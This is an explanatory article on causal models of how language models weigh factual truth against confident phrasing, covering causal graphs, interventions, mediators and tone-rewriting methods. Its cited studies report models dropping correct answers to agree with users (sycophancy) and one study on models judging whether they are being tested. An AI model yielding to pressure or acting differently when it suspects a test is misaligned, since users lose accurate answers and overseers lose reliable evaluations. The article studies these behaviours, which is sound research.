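# Causal models of how language models weigh factuality against confident phrasing

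## The question and the causal terms it needs

When people use a large language model to answer questions, check claims or grade writing, its output can depend on both whether a claim is true, as far as training lets the model tell, and how confident the wording sounds. These two features often don't match, because people state falsehoods confidently and hedge true claims. Causal models, which are diagrams and equations that describe what influences what, offer a way to work out how much each feature contributes to the language model's response.

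Here is one statement about Australia's capital, which is Canberra, in four versions:

| | Hedged | Emphatic |
|---|---|---|
| True | Canberra might be the capital of Australia. | Canberra is definitely the capital of Australia. |
| False | Sydney might be the capital of Australia. | Sydney is definitely the capital of Australia. |

Each sentence can be put into a prompt that then asks the model to name the capital. Sentences in the same column differ only in truth, and those in the same row differ only in tone. The question is how much each difference changes the model's answer. The two could also interact. For example, "definitely" might have no effect for a capital as famous as Canberra but a large effect for a country that rarely came up in training.

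The same question arises when the model grades a text. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, cite earlier studies in which words of doubt and certainty swayed models' judgments of accuracy. Tone is a possible cause when it appears in a prompt or a graded text, but when the model writes the answer itself, tone is part of the output and so an effect to explain.

### Truth, tone, certainty and calibration

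Factuality is whether a claim is true, however it is worded. *Factual Confidence of LLMs* (Mahaut, Aina and colleagues, 2024) defines a statement as factual if a true fact supports it. Different statements can express the same fact, so "Paris is a city in France" and "Paris is a French city" are either both true or both false.

Confident phrasing is how certain the wording of a claim sounds. It depends largely on epistemic markers, words and phrases that signal certainty, doubt or source. *Navigating the Grey Area* (2023) sorts them into weakeners and strengtheners. Weakeners include "plausibility shields" such as "I think", which lower the speaker's commitment, and "approximators" such as "about" or "somewhat", which loosen the claim itself. Strengtheners include factive verbs such as "know", which presuppose that what follows is true. Phrases that name a source, such as "according to",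 can weaken or strengthen a claim.

Approximators can change whether a sentence is true, because a looser claim is easier to satisfy. *Truth of Varying Shades*, by Rashkin, Choi and colleagues, gives an example from the fact-checking site PolitiFact: "You cannot get ebola from just riding on a plane or a bus." The sentence is true only because of the word "just". Shields leave the core claim unchanged, so "I think Sydney is the capital" and "Sydney is the capital" share the same one. Factuality here refers to that core claim.

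Internal certainty is how strongly a model's own probabilities, or its repeated answers, favour the answer it gives. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured it on multiple-choice tasks as the probability the model assigned to its chosen option. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) asked the model the same question several more times and counted how many of the new answers contradicted the original. If two out of ten do, internal certainty is 0.8.

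How sure a model sounds may be a poor guide to its internal certainty. Zhang and colleagues tested something close to this by asking 30 models to rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 10. Across eight classification tasks, the correlation between that rating and the internal probability averaged only 0.135 at the level of individual questions, where 1 would be a perfect linear match and 0 no linear relation. Neither quantity measures whether an answer is true, since a model can consistently give a wrong answer, such as "Sydney" for the capital of Australia.

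A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, which can only be judged over many answers. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), models had to choose among ten phrases, each with a probability range, from "No chance" (0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1). On this scale, a calibrated model is right on 80% to 90% of the answers it labels "Highly likely".

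Faithfulness is the match between a response's tone and the model's internal certainty. *MetaFaith* (2025) scores it as one minus the average gap between how decisive each assertion sounds and how confident the model is in it. For example, in the response "Obama is an American politician, possibly born in 1961", if "possibly" sounds like 0.5 and the model's internal confidence in the date is 0.9, the gap for that assertion is 0.4. A model can be perfectly faithful on a question and still be wrong, for example if it always answers that Australia's capital is "definitely Sydney".

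### How truth reaches a model

The truth of a claim can affect a model's output only through stored knowledge, meaning what training has left in the model's weights, or through evidence in the prompt. If the Australian parliament moved the capital to Melbourne, all four sentences in the table would become false, but the model's responses to them would stay the same until the news appeared in a prompt or in new training data. So an experiment that compares "true" with "false" claims in practice compares claims that the model's stored knowledge favours with claims that it disfavours. The difference hardly matters for capitals, but it does for a widespread myth, because the model may have learned the myth from its training text and would then repeat it even without confident phrasing.

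K denotes stored knowledge, the probability the model assigns to a claim before anyone asserts it in the prompt. Mahaut and colleagues compared several ways to measure K, one of which is to ask the model whether the claim is true and record the probability it assigns to the word "Yes". They also found that confidence often changed when the claim was paraphrased, across the eight Falcon and Mistral models they tested. Those models are old, but the finding is a reason to measure K over several wordings. *Truth in Contrast* (2026) separates the world from the model in its notation, using one symbol for the true distribution of factual claims, which nobody can observe, and another for the language model's stand-in.

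It helps to express K in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), because probabilities bunch up near 0 and 1. A probability of 50% is 0 in log-odds, about 95% is +3 and about 5% is −3. The scale has no upper or lower limit. Independent pieces of evidence also add on this scale because, by Bayes' rule, the log-odds after seeing evidence equal the log-odds before, plus a term for how much likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

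### Graphs, equations and interventions

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Let P be the phrasing of a claim in the prompt and Y the endorsement, an output that treats the claim as true. One simple graph, for a prompt with no other evidence in it, has arrows from K to Y, from P to Y, and from the truth of the claim to K. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, points out that a graph's real assumptions lie in its missing arrows. An arrow means only that there may be a direct influence, of whatever strength, whereas a missing arrow means that there is none. This graph has no arrow from truth to Y, so truth can affect the endorsement only through K, which is the Melbourne point.

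The graph leaves open how the influences combine. A structural causal model adds an equation for each variable, with a noise term for whatever the equation leaves out. For example:

L = K + 2P, and the model endorses the claim if L + U > 0

P is 1 for emphatic wording and 0 for hedged wording. U is noise, including the randomness in how a language model picks its words. If U has the standard logistic distribution, L is exactly the log-odds of endorsement. With K = −3 for Sydney, the hedged sentence gives L = −3 and a 5% chance of endorsement, and the emphatic one gives L = −1 and a 27% chance. Both the 2 and the plus sign in L = K + 2P are invented. In rival graphs, tone acts through other variables or has no effect, so their equations differ.

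An intervention sets a variable to a value from outside, overriding its usual causes. Setting P to emphatic is written do(P = emphatic). This replaces the equation for P with a constant and leaves the other equations unchanged. In the graph, it removes every arrow into P. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives the example of a gas grill whose flame normally depends on the gas level and the igniter. Pouring in kerosene and lighting it with a match sets the flame regardless of the knob's position, but how the meat cooks still depends on the flame in the same way.

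Language models are unusually convenient for this because a researcher can run the same model, with the same weights, on all four sentences. A drug trial has to give the drug to some patients and a placebo to others, and rely on chance to make the groups alike. With language models, it is still difficult to change the tone of a sentence without changing something else about it.

### Why observation misleads

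Given unedited claims written by people, models would probably endorse the confident ones more often, but this result would prove very little.

Suppose half of all claims come from careful sources and half from careless ones. Careful sources write emphatically 80% of the time and are right 95% of the time. For careless sources the figures are 40% and 60%. Within each kind of source, tone has nothing to do with truth. Pool the claims, though, and 83% of the emphatic ones are true against 69% of the hedged ones. Now intervene and make everyone write emphatically. The share of true claims is 77.5%, and it is also 77.5% if everyone hedges. (These numbers are made up. The encyclopedia has a starker case, in which a potassium deficiency makes a woman both eat bananas and suffer migraines. She has a migraine on 65% of banana days and 12% of the others, but forcing or forbidding the banana leaves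 the chance at 26% either way.)

The source is a confounder, a common cause that makes two variables correlate without either causing the other. A model that ignored tone would still endorse more of the emphatic claims in this pool, because more of them are true and its stored knowledge tends to favour true claims. Editing the tone by hand removes the arrow from source to phrasing, so the pattern disappears unless tone itself affects the model.

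In real text, the association between assertive wording and truth varies in direction. Rashkin and colleagues compared trusted news articles with articles from seven satirical, hoax and propaganda sites. The unreliable articles used assertive words 0.84 times as often as the trusted ones and hedging words 1.19 times as often, although propaganda was more assertive than the other unreliable kinds. They sorted the articles by publisher and did not check each claim, so their ratios describe differences between sources, and a confounder would operate at that level. *Written and spoken corpus of real and fake social media postings* (2023) found that fake COVID-19 posts were more assertive than real ones, both in writing and in TikTok speech. This reversal suggests that the connection between tone and truth depends on the corpus.

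Pearl's general rule is that associations alone cannot establish a causal claim; some causal assumption must always come from outside the data. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, likewise define the field as the study of the consequences of interventions, which requires assumptions beyond those of ordinary statistics. Tone may still matter to a model even though it does not make claims true. A model that learned from text in which careful people sound sure might well use confident phrasing as a clue that a claim is true.

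### Counterfactuals and mediators

An intervention shows what happens in general when the tone changes. A counterfactual concerns one particular output. For example, if the model has just endorsed "Sydney is definitely the capital", we ask whether it would have done so had the sentence been hedged and everything else, including chance, stayed the same. The encyclopedia describes three steps for answering this: updating the noise based on what happened, setting the variable to its new value, and recomputing the outcome.

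In the toy equations, the emphatic sentence has L = −1, so an endorsement means that U was above 1. The hedged sentence has L = −3 and is endorsed only if U is above 3. About 18% of draws above 1 are also above 3, so this endorsement would have survived the hedge with a probability of 18%, while a fresh run on the hedged sentence has only a 5% chance of producing one. The other 82% is the probability that the emphasis was necessary for this endorsement. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) does the equivalent for whole sentences by rewriting the language model so that the random draw is a separate variable, which can be inferred from the text and reused.

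A mediator is a variable through which one variable influences another. For example, stored knowledge mediates the influence of truth on endorsement. Tone might have a mediator too. Let E be the model's internal estimate, after processing the prompt, that the claim is true. Some researchers look for this estimate as a direction in the model's activations. The word "definitely" could raise E, which could then raise endorsement, or it could raise endorsement without changing E. The influence through E is the indirect effect, and the rest is the direct effect.

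Isolating the direct effect requires holding E fixed, and Pearl insists that this means setting it by intervention, not selecting cases where it happens to be equal. Suppose E = K + 2P. If an emphatic claim and a hedged claim have the same E, K must be 2 lower for the emphatic one. If K also influences endorsement by some other route, the emphatic claims in the matched set will be endorsed less, and confidence will appear to reduce endorsement.

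### Interaction and the choice of scale

Two causes interact when the effect of one depends on the level of the other. The grill's flame equals the gas level times the igniter, so turning up the gas does nothing until someone presses the igniter. Tone and stored knowledge would interact if, say, emphasis affected the model only on claims where K is close to 0.

Whether an interaction appears can depend on the scale. The toy equation has no interaction in log-odds, because emphasis adds 2 whatever K is. In percentages, the same 2 raises a claim with K = 0 from 50% to 88%, a claim with K = −3 from 5% to 27%, and a claim with K = +3 from 95% to just over 99%. Someone who looked only at percentages would conclude that emphasis matters a great deal for obscure claims and hardly at all for famous truths.

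## Five causal graphs and what each predicts

Stored knowledge and confident phrasing could combine in several ways to produce an endorsement. No published paper appears to include both in one causal graph, so the five graphs below are new, though assembled from published pieces. As before, K is stored knowledge in log-odds, P is phrasing (0 for hedged, 1 for confident), E is the internal estimate of truth, and L is the log-odds of the endorsement Y. All the coefficients, and the percentages calculated from them, are invented.

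### The graphs and their equations

In the truth-only graph, K influences E and E influences Y. No arrow leaves P.

L = K

A model like this endorses "Sydney might be the capital of Australia" and "Sydney is definitely the capital of Australia" equally often. Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026) describe a similar ideal in *Correction or Manipulation?*, which studies how models respond when a user disputes their answer. They write the model's threshold for giving way as a baseline plus a coefficient times the strength of the user's message, and the coefficient is zero for a properly vigilant model.

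In the separate-effects graph, P has its own arrow to Y, which bypasses E.

E = K, and L = E + 1.5P

The model's estimate of truth stays the same while its answer changes. In *Resist and Update*, Yang and Yeung (2026) identify this pattern in models that drop a correct answer under pressure from a user. They call it a "report-stage" failure because the original belief can still be recovered.

In the phrasing-as-evidence graph, the arrow from P goes to E, and phrasing reaches the answer only through it.

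E = K + 1.5P, and L = E

In this graph, the word "definitely" works as a clue that the claim is true. The graph requires E to be a mediator, and there is some support for this. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Truth-value judgment in language models* that directions in a model's activations that predict truth are among the causal mediators through which the model takes in information from its context.

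Both of these graphs add a fixed amount to K, as does their closest published counterpart. In *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026) gave models questions with one true and one false option and measured the log-probability of the true answer minus that of the false one. A user's endorsement of the false option pushes this margin down, and the answer flips when the push is larger than the margin. With two options, the log-odds of the false answer is the negative of the margin, so the answer flips when K plus the push is above 0. They do not say whether the push acts on an estimate of truth or only on the answer.

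In the weighting graph, phrasing determines how much influence the claim has relative to K. Let w be the weight on the claim, with w = 0.1 for hedged wording and w = 0.4 for confident wording.

E = (1 − w)K + 3w, and L = E

The 3 is the log-odds, equivalent to a probability of about 95%, that the model would reach if it fully trusted the claim. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) derive a similar compromise for an ideal reader who learns a coin's chance of heads from a source that is right with probability r and otherwise uninformative. Before any tosses, the reader's prediction is r times the stated chance plus (1 − r) times 50%. If the source puts the chance at 90%, the reader predicts 88% when r is 0.95 and 72% when r is 0.55. Their model averages probabilities, whereas the weighting graph averages log-odds, but in both the speaker's apparent reliability sets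 the weight.

In the common-source graph, phrasing changes the model's guess, S, about what kind of writer or text it is dealing with. For simplicity, S equals P. S influences the model's answer about the claim and its answer to any other question, whose stored log-odds are K′.

E = K, with L = K + 1.5S for the claim and L′ = K′ + 0.5S for an unrelated question

This graph draws on the persona hypothesis, which holds that a language model infers what kind of writer produced a text and answers as that writer would. Writing style alone can change this inference. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) put programming questions next to paragraphs in the style of either an AI researcher or an ordinary user, then asked models whether they were in a test or talking to a real user. The researcher's style raised the share of "test" answers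 by 13 to 27 percentage points in every model they tried. However, the two styles differed in technical vocabulary and citations, not specifically in how confident they sounded.

The table gives the endorsement rate under each graph, first for hedged and then for confident wording. The separate-effects, phrasing-as-evidence and common-source graphs share a column because they predict the same rates for the claim itself.

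| Stored knowledge | Truth only | Separate effects, phrasing as evidence, common source | Weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| K = −3 (a claim like "Sydney") | 5% → 5% | 5% → 18% | 8% → 35% |
| K = 0 (the model has no idea) | 50% → 50% | 50% → 82% | 57% → 77% |
| K = +3 (a claim like "Canberra") | 95% → 95% | 95% → 99% | 95% → 95% |
| Shift in log-odds, top to bottom | 0, 0, 0 | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.8, 0.9, 0 |

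### Constant shifts that look like interactions

The rises in the middle column are uneven, at 13, 32 and 4 percentage points, only because of the scale, as in the earlier toy equation.

The weighting graph does contain an interaction. Its shift is 0.3 × (3 − K), so confident wording matters most for the claims the model finds least plausible. The shift turns negative when K exceeds +3. At K = +5, hedged wording gives L = 4.8 and confident wording gives 4.2, because confident wording puts more weight on the claim, which pulls the model back towards 95%. This odd prediction is useful because none of the other graphs can produce it.

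The choice of scale also affects published scores. In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) nudge a model towards an answer and then away from it, and take the base-10 logarithm of the ratio between the two rates at which it gives that answer. Suppose the first nudge adds 1.5 to the log-odds and the second subtracts 1.5. The score is then 1.22 for K = −3, 0.65 for K = 0 and 0.08 for K = +3, although the nudges are equally strong each time. So when they find higher scores on one dataset than on another, part of the gap may come from how often the models gave the reference answer to begin with.

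In experiments by De Marez and colleagues, a user asserted a false answer at four levels of certainty, from very unsure to very sure, and the models switched to it 17%, 24%, 34% and 47% of the time. They describe the rise as accelerating, which is true in percentage points, where the steps are 7, 10 and 13. In log-odds the steps are 0.43, 0.49 and 0.54, which is much closer to a steady rise. The total rise in log-odds is about 1.5, the same as the invented coefficient, but the match means little because these rates pool 56 models and many questions with different values of K, and pooling generally makes a shift look smaller than it is for any single question.

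The log-odds scale is a good default because effects often add up on it. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 example answers in the voice of a persona, such as a narcissist, while adding a vector to its activations that pushed it towards the same persona. They modelled the log-odds of a persona-like answer as the sum of a constant, a term that grows with the number of examples, and a term proportional to the strength of the push. Predictions from this sum correlated at 0.98 with Llama's behaviour on held-out data. Converted to probabilities, the sum follows an S-shaped curve, so one more example can have almost no effect or change the behaviour abruptly, depending on how likely a persona-like answer already is.

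Even if effects add on the log-odds scale, shifts are not comparable between models. In experiments by De Marez and colleagues, the margins of instruction-tuned models varied 3.9 times as widely as those of their untuned counterparts. The tuned models also moved further under the same pressure, by a median of 2.67 logits, but dividing each shift by the model's own spread of margins nearly eliminated the difference. A coefficient of 1.5 could therefore be a large effect in one model and a small one in another.

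### Separating a changed answer from a changed estimate

The separate-effects graph and the phrasing-as-evidence graph both give L = K + 1.5P, so no amount of data on the claim itself can distinguish them. They differ in E's role, so a test has to involve E.

One way to test whether phrasing works only through E is to hold E fixed. Suppose a researcher sets E to its value after the hedged sentence about Sydney, then runs the emphatic sentence. If phrasing works only through E, endorsement drops from 18% back to 5%. If phrasing has its own arrow to the answer, endorsement stays at 18%. Researchers attempt this test with interchange interventions, which copy part of a model's internal state from one input to another. In a real model, phrasing could also work both ways. If 1.0 of the 1.5 went through E and 0.5 went directly to the answer, endorsement with E held fixed would be about 8%.

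The other way is to ask about what the claim implies, which needs no access to the model's internals. If Sydney is the capital, the federal parliament sits in Sydney and the capital lies in New South Wales. A model whose estimate that Sydney is the capital has risen should become more likely to give those answers too, while a model that has only gone along with the user should answer as before.

This test should ask the follow-up question in a fresh run, where the model has seen the emphatic sentence but has not yet answered the original question. Otherwise, a model that has just written "Sydney is the capital" may stick to Sydney in its next answer for the sake of consistency, whatever its estimate. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. They asked Gemma 3 12B for the latitude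 of a city, gave it advice from another model and let it answer again. It changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the prompt hid its first answer, but only 13.1% of the time when the prompt showed it.

A null result is harder to interpret, because models may simply be bad at drawing consequences. Li and colleagues cite Cohen and colleagues (2024), who found that when researchers edit a fact in a model, the change often does not carry over to other facts that depend on it. A useful control would be to give the model a plain report that the capital has moved and check that its follow-up answers change to match. Only if they do would unchanged answers after "definitely" count against the hypothesis that the model treats phrasing as evidence.

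A model may not have a single E. Li and colleagues gave models evidence about a coin and measured their expectations in two ways, as a prediction of the next toss and as an explicit estimate. With Llama-3.1-8B, the next-toss prediction followed a written record of 64 tosses fairly closely, with a slope of 0.74 where 1 means following it completely, and ignored a statement of the coin's bias (0.01). The explicit estimate did the reverse. The two measures were closer in two of the larger models, and Li and colleagues cite Smolin and Wilder (2026), who found that one underlying degree of belief predicts the outputs of strong models. For small models, the data may not support a single E in the graph, and phrasing could change one measure without changing the other.

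A model can also give the same answer in two cases but respond differently to later evidence. Li and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B by adding a vector that made them predict heads as often as they would after a real record of tosses. After sixteen new tosses, at most 12% of the steered content remained in Llama-3.1-8B and at most 24% in Qwen3-8B, compared with 42% and 43% for a genuine record. In a third model, Qwen3.8-27B, the steered prediction lasted at least as well as a genuine one. Confident phrasing may not behave like a steering vector, but the comparison suggests testing how much of the shift it causes survives when contrary evidence follows the confident claim.

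### When yielding to confident wording is rational

A model that moves towards a confident false claim has made an error, but the error may be reasonable, because a Bayesian reader treats what people say as evidence. Suppose a claim is either true or false, and speakers who word it in a given way are right with probability r. Their statement adds ln(r/(1 − r)) to the reader's log-odds that the claim is true. A speaker who is right half the time adds nothing, and one who is right 95% of the time adds about 3. The rational effect of confident over hedged wording is the value of this term for confident speakers minus its value for hedging speakers.

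In the made-up pool of careful and careless sources, where 83% of emphatic claims and 69% of hedged ones were true, an emphatic claim adds 1.61 to the reader's log-odds and a hedged claim adds 0.79. (The graphs simplify this by having a hedged claim add nothing.) The rational shift from tone is therefore 0.82, whatever K is, as long as the speakers' errors are independent of the reader's own. A reader who makes this shift fits the phrasing-as-evidence graph, with 0.82 in place of 1.5. A shift of 1.5 would be too large unless emphatic claims were true about 91% of the time.

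Under the same formula, if confident claims are no more accurate than hedged ones, the shift is zero and the truth-only graph is the rational one. If confident claims are less accurate, confident wording should lower endorsement. The link between tone and truth varies from one corpus to another, so the right coefficient does too.

Some researchers think wording alone never justifies a shift in a model's answer. Bhalla and Gligorić argue that a model that changes its answer because a user expresses certainty, without adding new content, is responding to social pressure. Basta and colleagues support this view by arguing that claims about oneself are easy to make, so they carry little information when the speaker's interests may differ from the listener's. A model should therefore give no weight to users' claims about themselves when it cannot check them and the user has no record of reliability.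 However, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, hold that a rational agent should treat a user's opinion as evidence.

If people who are wrong write "definitely" as freely as people who are right, the formula gives zero and Basta and colleagues are correct. But if people mostly sound surer when they are right, a confident tone is evidence even when the reader has no record of this speaker. The case for ignoring tone is strongest where users gain from being believed, as when someone asks a customer-support system to change an account, and weaker where they have no reason to bluff.

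When an experimenter sets the tone of a claim by hand, tone no longer depends on whether the claim is true. Within the experiment, "definitely" is not evidence that a claim is true, and any shift it causes in the model's judgment is a mistake. But the model cannot distinguish such an experiment from ordinary text, where the same reliance on tone could make its judgments more accurate. The experiment can measure the size of the coefficient on tone, but judging whether it is too large also requires measuring how often confident claims are true in the text the model actually encounters.

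A cleaner approach is to state the speaker's reliability in the prompt, so that the right answer can be calculated. In the benchmark of Yang and Yeung, each episode hides one of two equally likely states of the world. The prompt gives signals with stated likelihood ratios, and the correct log-odds are the sum of the logs of those ratios. The model should weigh a user's opinion by the user's stated reliability, and ignore a user who is no better than chance. Yet Qwen2.5-7B abandoned its answer 54% of the time when such a user disagreed, almost as often as when the prompt described the user as an expert (60%).

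Kumaran and colleagues applied the same logic to advice whose accuracy was stated. If a model is 80% sure of one option and an adviser who is right 70% of the time picks the other, the ideal confidence in the first option is 63%. The models overweighted advice that contradicted them, compared with advice that agreed. The weighting graph also predicts a larger shift when K opposes the claim, although these experiments varied the adviser's accuracy, not tone.

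Evidence on whether models attend to credibility is mixed. In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), models agreed with users' incorrect opinions 63.7% of the time on average, and describing the user as a beginner or as advanced changed no model's rate by more than 4.4%. De Marez and colleagues found a larger difference between outside sources. Models switched to a wrong answer 55% of the time when a domain expert backed it and 21% when a majority did. Models may discount what users say about themselves but not what users report about others, though these experiments differ in too many ways to settle that.

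### Measuring the departure from Bayes' rule

*BASIL*, the framework of Atwell and colleagues, tries to separate a rational update from a merely agreeable one without knowing the true answer. It first asks the model how likely an outcome is, and how likely some evidence would be if the outcome did occur and if it did not. Bayes' rule turns these into the probability that the model ought to give after seeing the evidence. BASIL then asks the model directly for that probability under three conditions: no opinion in the prompt, a third party who expects the outcome, and a user who expects it.

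The descriptive measure is the change in log-odds from one condition to another. Suppose a model gives a 65% probability that a negotiation ends in a deal when no opinion is stated, 70% when a third party expects a deal, and 80% when the user does. The total shift is 0.77, of which 0.23 comes from the presence of an opinion and 0.54 from the opinion being the user's own. In the experiments, which covered negotiations and other conversations, moral judgments and cultural norms, this second part ranged from 0.07 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.16 for Llama 3.2 1B when the models stated a probability directly.

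The normative measure is the change in error. If the model's own figures imply 75%, its error in the example falls from 10 points to 5, because the user's opinion happened to push a cautious model in the right direction. Had the model started at 85% and moved to 92%, its error would have grown from 10 points to 17. Atwell and colleagues take the root mean square over many cases and find the same pattern. Error rose when the model had already overshot its Bayesian figure and fell in almost all cases when it had undershot. The rise was nearly guaranteed, since they looked at cases in which the user's opinion had raised the probability, and raising a number that is already too high increases the error. The fall calls for caution, because error can also drop when one bias cancels another.

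Both measures can be applied to phrasing. The descriptive measure becomes the log-odds shift from hedged to confident wording, which is 1.5 in three of the graphs. For the normative measure, a researcher would ask the model how likely a speaker is to sound this sure if the claim is true and if it is false, then compute the shift those answers imply. Answers of 50% and 10% would justify adding 1.61 to the log-odds for an emphatic claim. Atwell and colleagues have one small result of this sort. Replacing "thinks" with "is pretty sure" for Llama 3.2 3B raised the total change on their measure from 0.48 to 1.11, but they did not test whether the model's own estimates of how people who sound sure behave justified the difference.

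Passing such a test would show only that a model updates consistently with its own assumptions. A model that wrongly assumes confident speakers are always right could still pass. Atwell and colleagues also don't assume that the probabilities a model states match anything inside it, so neither measure can show whether the model's estimate changed or only its answer.

### Effects on unrelated questions

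Only the common-source graph predicts that the statement "Sydney is definitely the capital of Australia" will also change the model's answer to a chemistry question. With an invented coefficient of 0.5, the answer goes from 50% to 62% at K′ = 0 and from 95% to 97% at K′ = +3. The other four graphs have no path from P to that answer, so they predict exactly zero effect.

Such an effect would make little sense in an ordinary reader, who would trust a careless writer less but would still know as much chemistry as before. It makes more sense in a system that learned by predicting how texts continue, because a careless writer who has made one mistake is more likely to make another.

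The effect could go in either direction, because the guess about the writer also depends on how plausible the claim is. In the made-up pool, emphatic wording alone raises the probability of a careful source from 50% to 67%. But if the reader gives the claim only a 5% chance of being true, that probability falls to 31% for an emphatic claim and 7% for a hedged one. A fuller graph would therefore have an arrow from K to S. With that arrow, a confident falsehood could damage the model's other answers while a confident truth improved them, and a study that averaged over both could find no effect.

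De Marez and colleagues provide indirect evidence on this. In one set of control prompts, the user claimed an identity, such as a child or a professor, without endorsing any answer, and fewer than 1% of answers flipped. That rules out large effects of knowing who is asking. But a shift of 0.5 in the log-odds could easily have gone unnoticed, because they kept only questions on which the model already favoured the true answer, and it had typically answered these correctly in 19 of 20 attempts. A better test would use questions on which the model is unsure and measure the log-odds directly.

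### Predictions of the five graphs

The table compares confident wording with hedged wording of the same claim. All shifts are in log-odds.

| Graph | Equation | Shift in endorsement of the claim | The same shift with E held fixed | Questions that follow from the claim | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Truth only | L = K | None | None | No change | No change |
| 2. Separate effects | E = K; L = E + 1.5P | 1.5 at every K | Still 1.5 | No change | No change |
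| 3. Phrasing as evidence | E = K + 1.5P; L = E | 1.5 at every K | None | Move with E | No change |
| 4. Weighting | E = (1 − w)K + 3w; L = E; w = 0.1 or 0.4 | 1.8 at K = −3, 0.9 at K = 0, none at K = +3, negative above that | None | Move with E | No change |
| 5. Common source | E = K; L = K + 1.5S; L′ = K′ + 0.5S; S = P | 1.5 at every K | Still 1.5 | Change, as other answers do | Change by 0.5 |

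## Changing how confident a claim sounds and nothing else

Testing the graphs' predictions requires pairs of texts that differ only in how confident they sound, which are hard to produce. To judge what a particular answer would have been under the other wording, a researcher must also hold randomness fixed, which is difficult too.

### Natural and isolated effects

Confident text often differs from hedged text in more than tone. It may be shorter, more formal or more detailed, and a model could be responding to any of these. This problem is called aliasing, where one attribute of a text comes with others that also affect the reader. In *TEXT-TRANSPORT*, Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2023) give the example of optimism, which tends to occur with positive emotion. If readers respond well to optimistic writing, they may be responding partly to the emotion.

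Because of aliasing, "the effect of confident wording" can mean two things. Let a be 1 for a confident text and 0 for a hedged one, r be everything else about the text, and Y(a, r) be the response.

- The natural effect is the average of Y(1, r), with r as it usually is in confident texts, minus the average of Y(0, r), with r as it usually is in hedged texts.
- The isolated effect is the average of Y(1, r) − Y(0, r), with r drawn from a single distribution, P*, for both.

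Suppose 70% of confident claims and 30% of hedged ones contain a precise figure. A figure raises endorsement by 10 percentage points, and confident wording raises it by 5. The isolated effect of confident wording is 5 points. The natural effect is 9 points, because confident claims contain figures 40 percentage points more often, which adds 4 points.

The 2023 paper concentrates on natural effects because it is hard to say what optimism without positive emotion would look like. The natural effect of confidence is also the one to measure for predicting how a model will treat real people who sound sure. However, estimating the arrows out of P in the five graphs requires the isolated effect.

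Even the isolated effect varies with P*. In *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2025), the same three researchers offer two practical choices for P*, either all the texts in a collection or only those that have the attribute. If the weighting graph is right, this choice matters a lot for tone, because tone would have almost no effect in a collection of famous truths and a large effect in a collection of falsehoods.

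### Templates and rewrites

The simplest way to change only how confident a claim sounds is to fill a template such as "Sydney ___ the capital of Australia" with "might be" or "is definitely". Everything outside the gap stays identical, but the filler words can differ in more than confidence. "Undoubtedly" is more formal than "definitely", so an effect found with one word may be specific to that word and not due to confidence in general. Comparing results across a dozen confident phrases and a dozen hedged ones reduces this risk. Templates also produce short, stiff sentences unlike most of what people type, and they are little use for rewording an existing paragraph.

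The alternative is to ask a language model to make a text sound more confident and change nothing else. This works on any text and the result reads naturally, but the model tends to make other changes too, such as correcting spelling, tidying the grammar or dropping a clause. A reader who is checking the tone can easily miss these changes.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, found a way to get a good estimate from flawed rewrites. They designed it for reward models, which give a text a score R, but the same steps would work for any numerical response. For confidence, the procedure would be:

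1. Label each text y as confident or hedged.
2. Have a language model rewrite the text in the opposite tone, with an instruction to change nothing else.
3. Have it rewrite the result back into the original tone.
4. Score both rewrites, and subtract the hedged one's score from the confident one's. Ignore the original text.
5. Average these differences.

Write Re(y, c) for a rewrite of y into a confident tone and Re(y, h) for a rewrite into a hedged one. The estimates are:

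For texts that began confident: average of R(Re(Re(y, h), c)) − R(Re(y, h))

For texts that began hedged: average of R(Re(y, c)) − R(Re(Re(y, c), h))

The overall effect is the mean of these two, weighted by the number of texts in each group. Keeping the groups separate is useful because hedging a confident text and making a hedged one confident may have effects of different sizes.

An example from their experiments shows why they discard the original. One film review began with a vowel and was full of typos, and a reward model scored it −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant and also fixed the typos without being asked. The score rose to −5.6. Comparing the original with this rewrite would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. When GPT-4o rewrote the rewrite to begin with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6. Because both rewrites have clean spelling,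 comparing them gives a difference of zero, as it should for something as irrelevant as the first letter.

Reber and colleagues then tested this at scale by adding more and more typos to the reviews that began with a vowel and none to the others. The true effect of the first letter should be about zero however many typos they added. The difference between the two groups' average scores moved further from zero as the typos increased, and so did the estimate from comparing originals with single rewrites. The estimate from double rewrites stayed near zero. On real reward models, double rewrites gave much smaller effects of length, complexity and helpfulness than the difference in average scores did.

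Reber and colleagues prove that the method is unbiased under two assumptions. The rewriting model's unintended changes must follow the same distribution in both directions, and the score must be a sum, with one part for the unintended changes and another for everything else. The first assumption may not hold for confidence, because adding hedges tends to lengthen a text and removing them tends to shorten it, so a difference in length would survive the second rewrite. The second assumption fails if, say, a typo lowers the score of a confident text more than that of a hedged one. Reber and colleagues tested sentiment, length, complexity and helpfulness, but not confidence, so the unintended changes may not cancel as well there.

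### Rewriting models raise certainty

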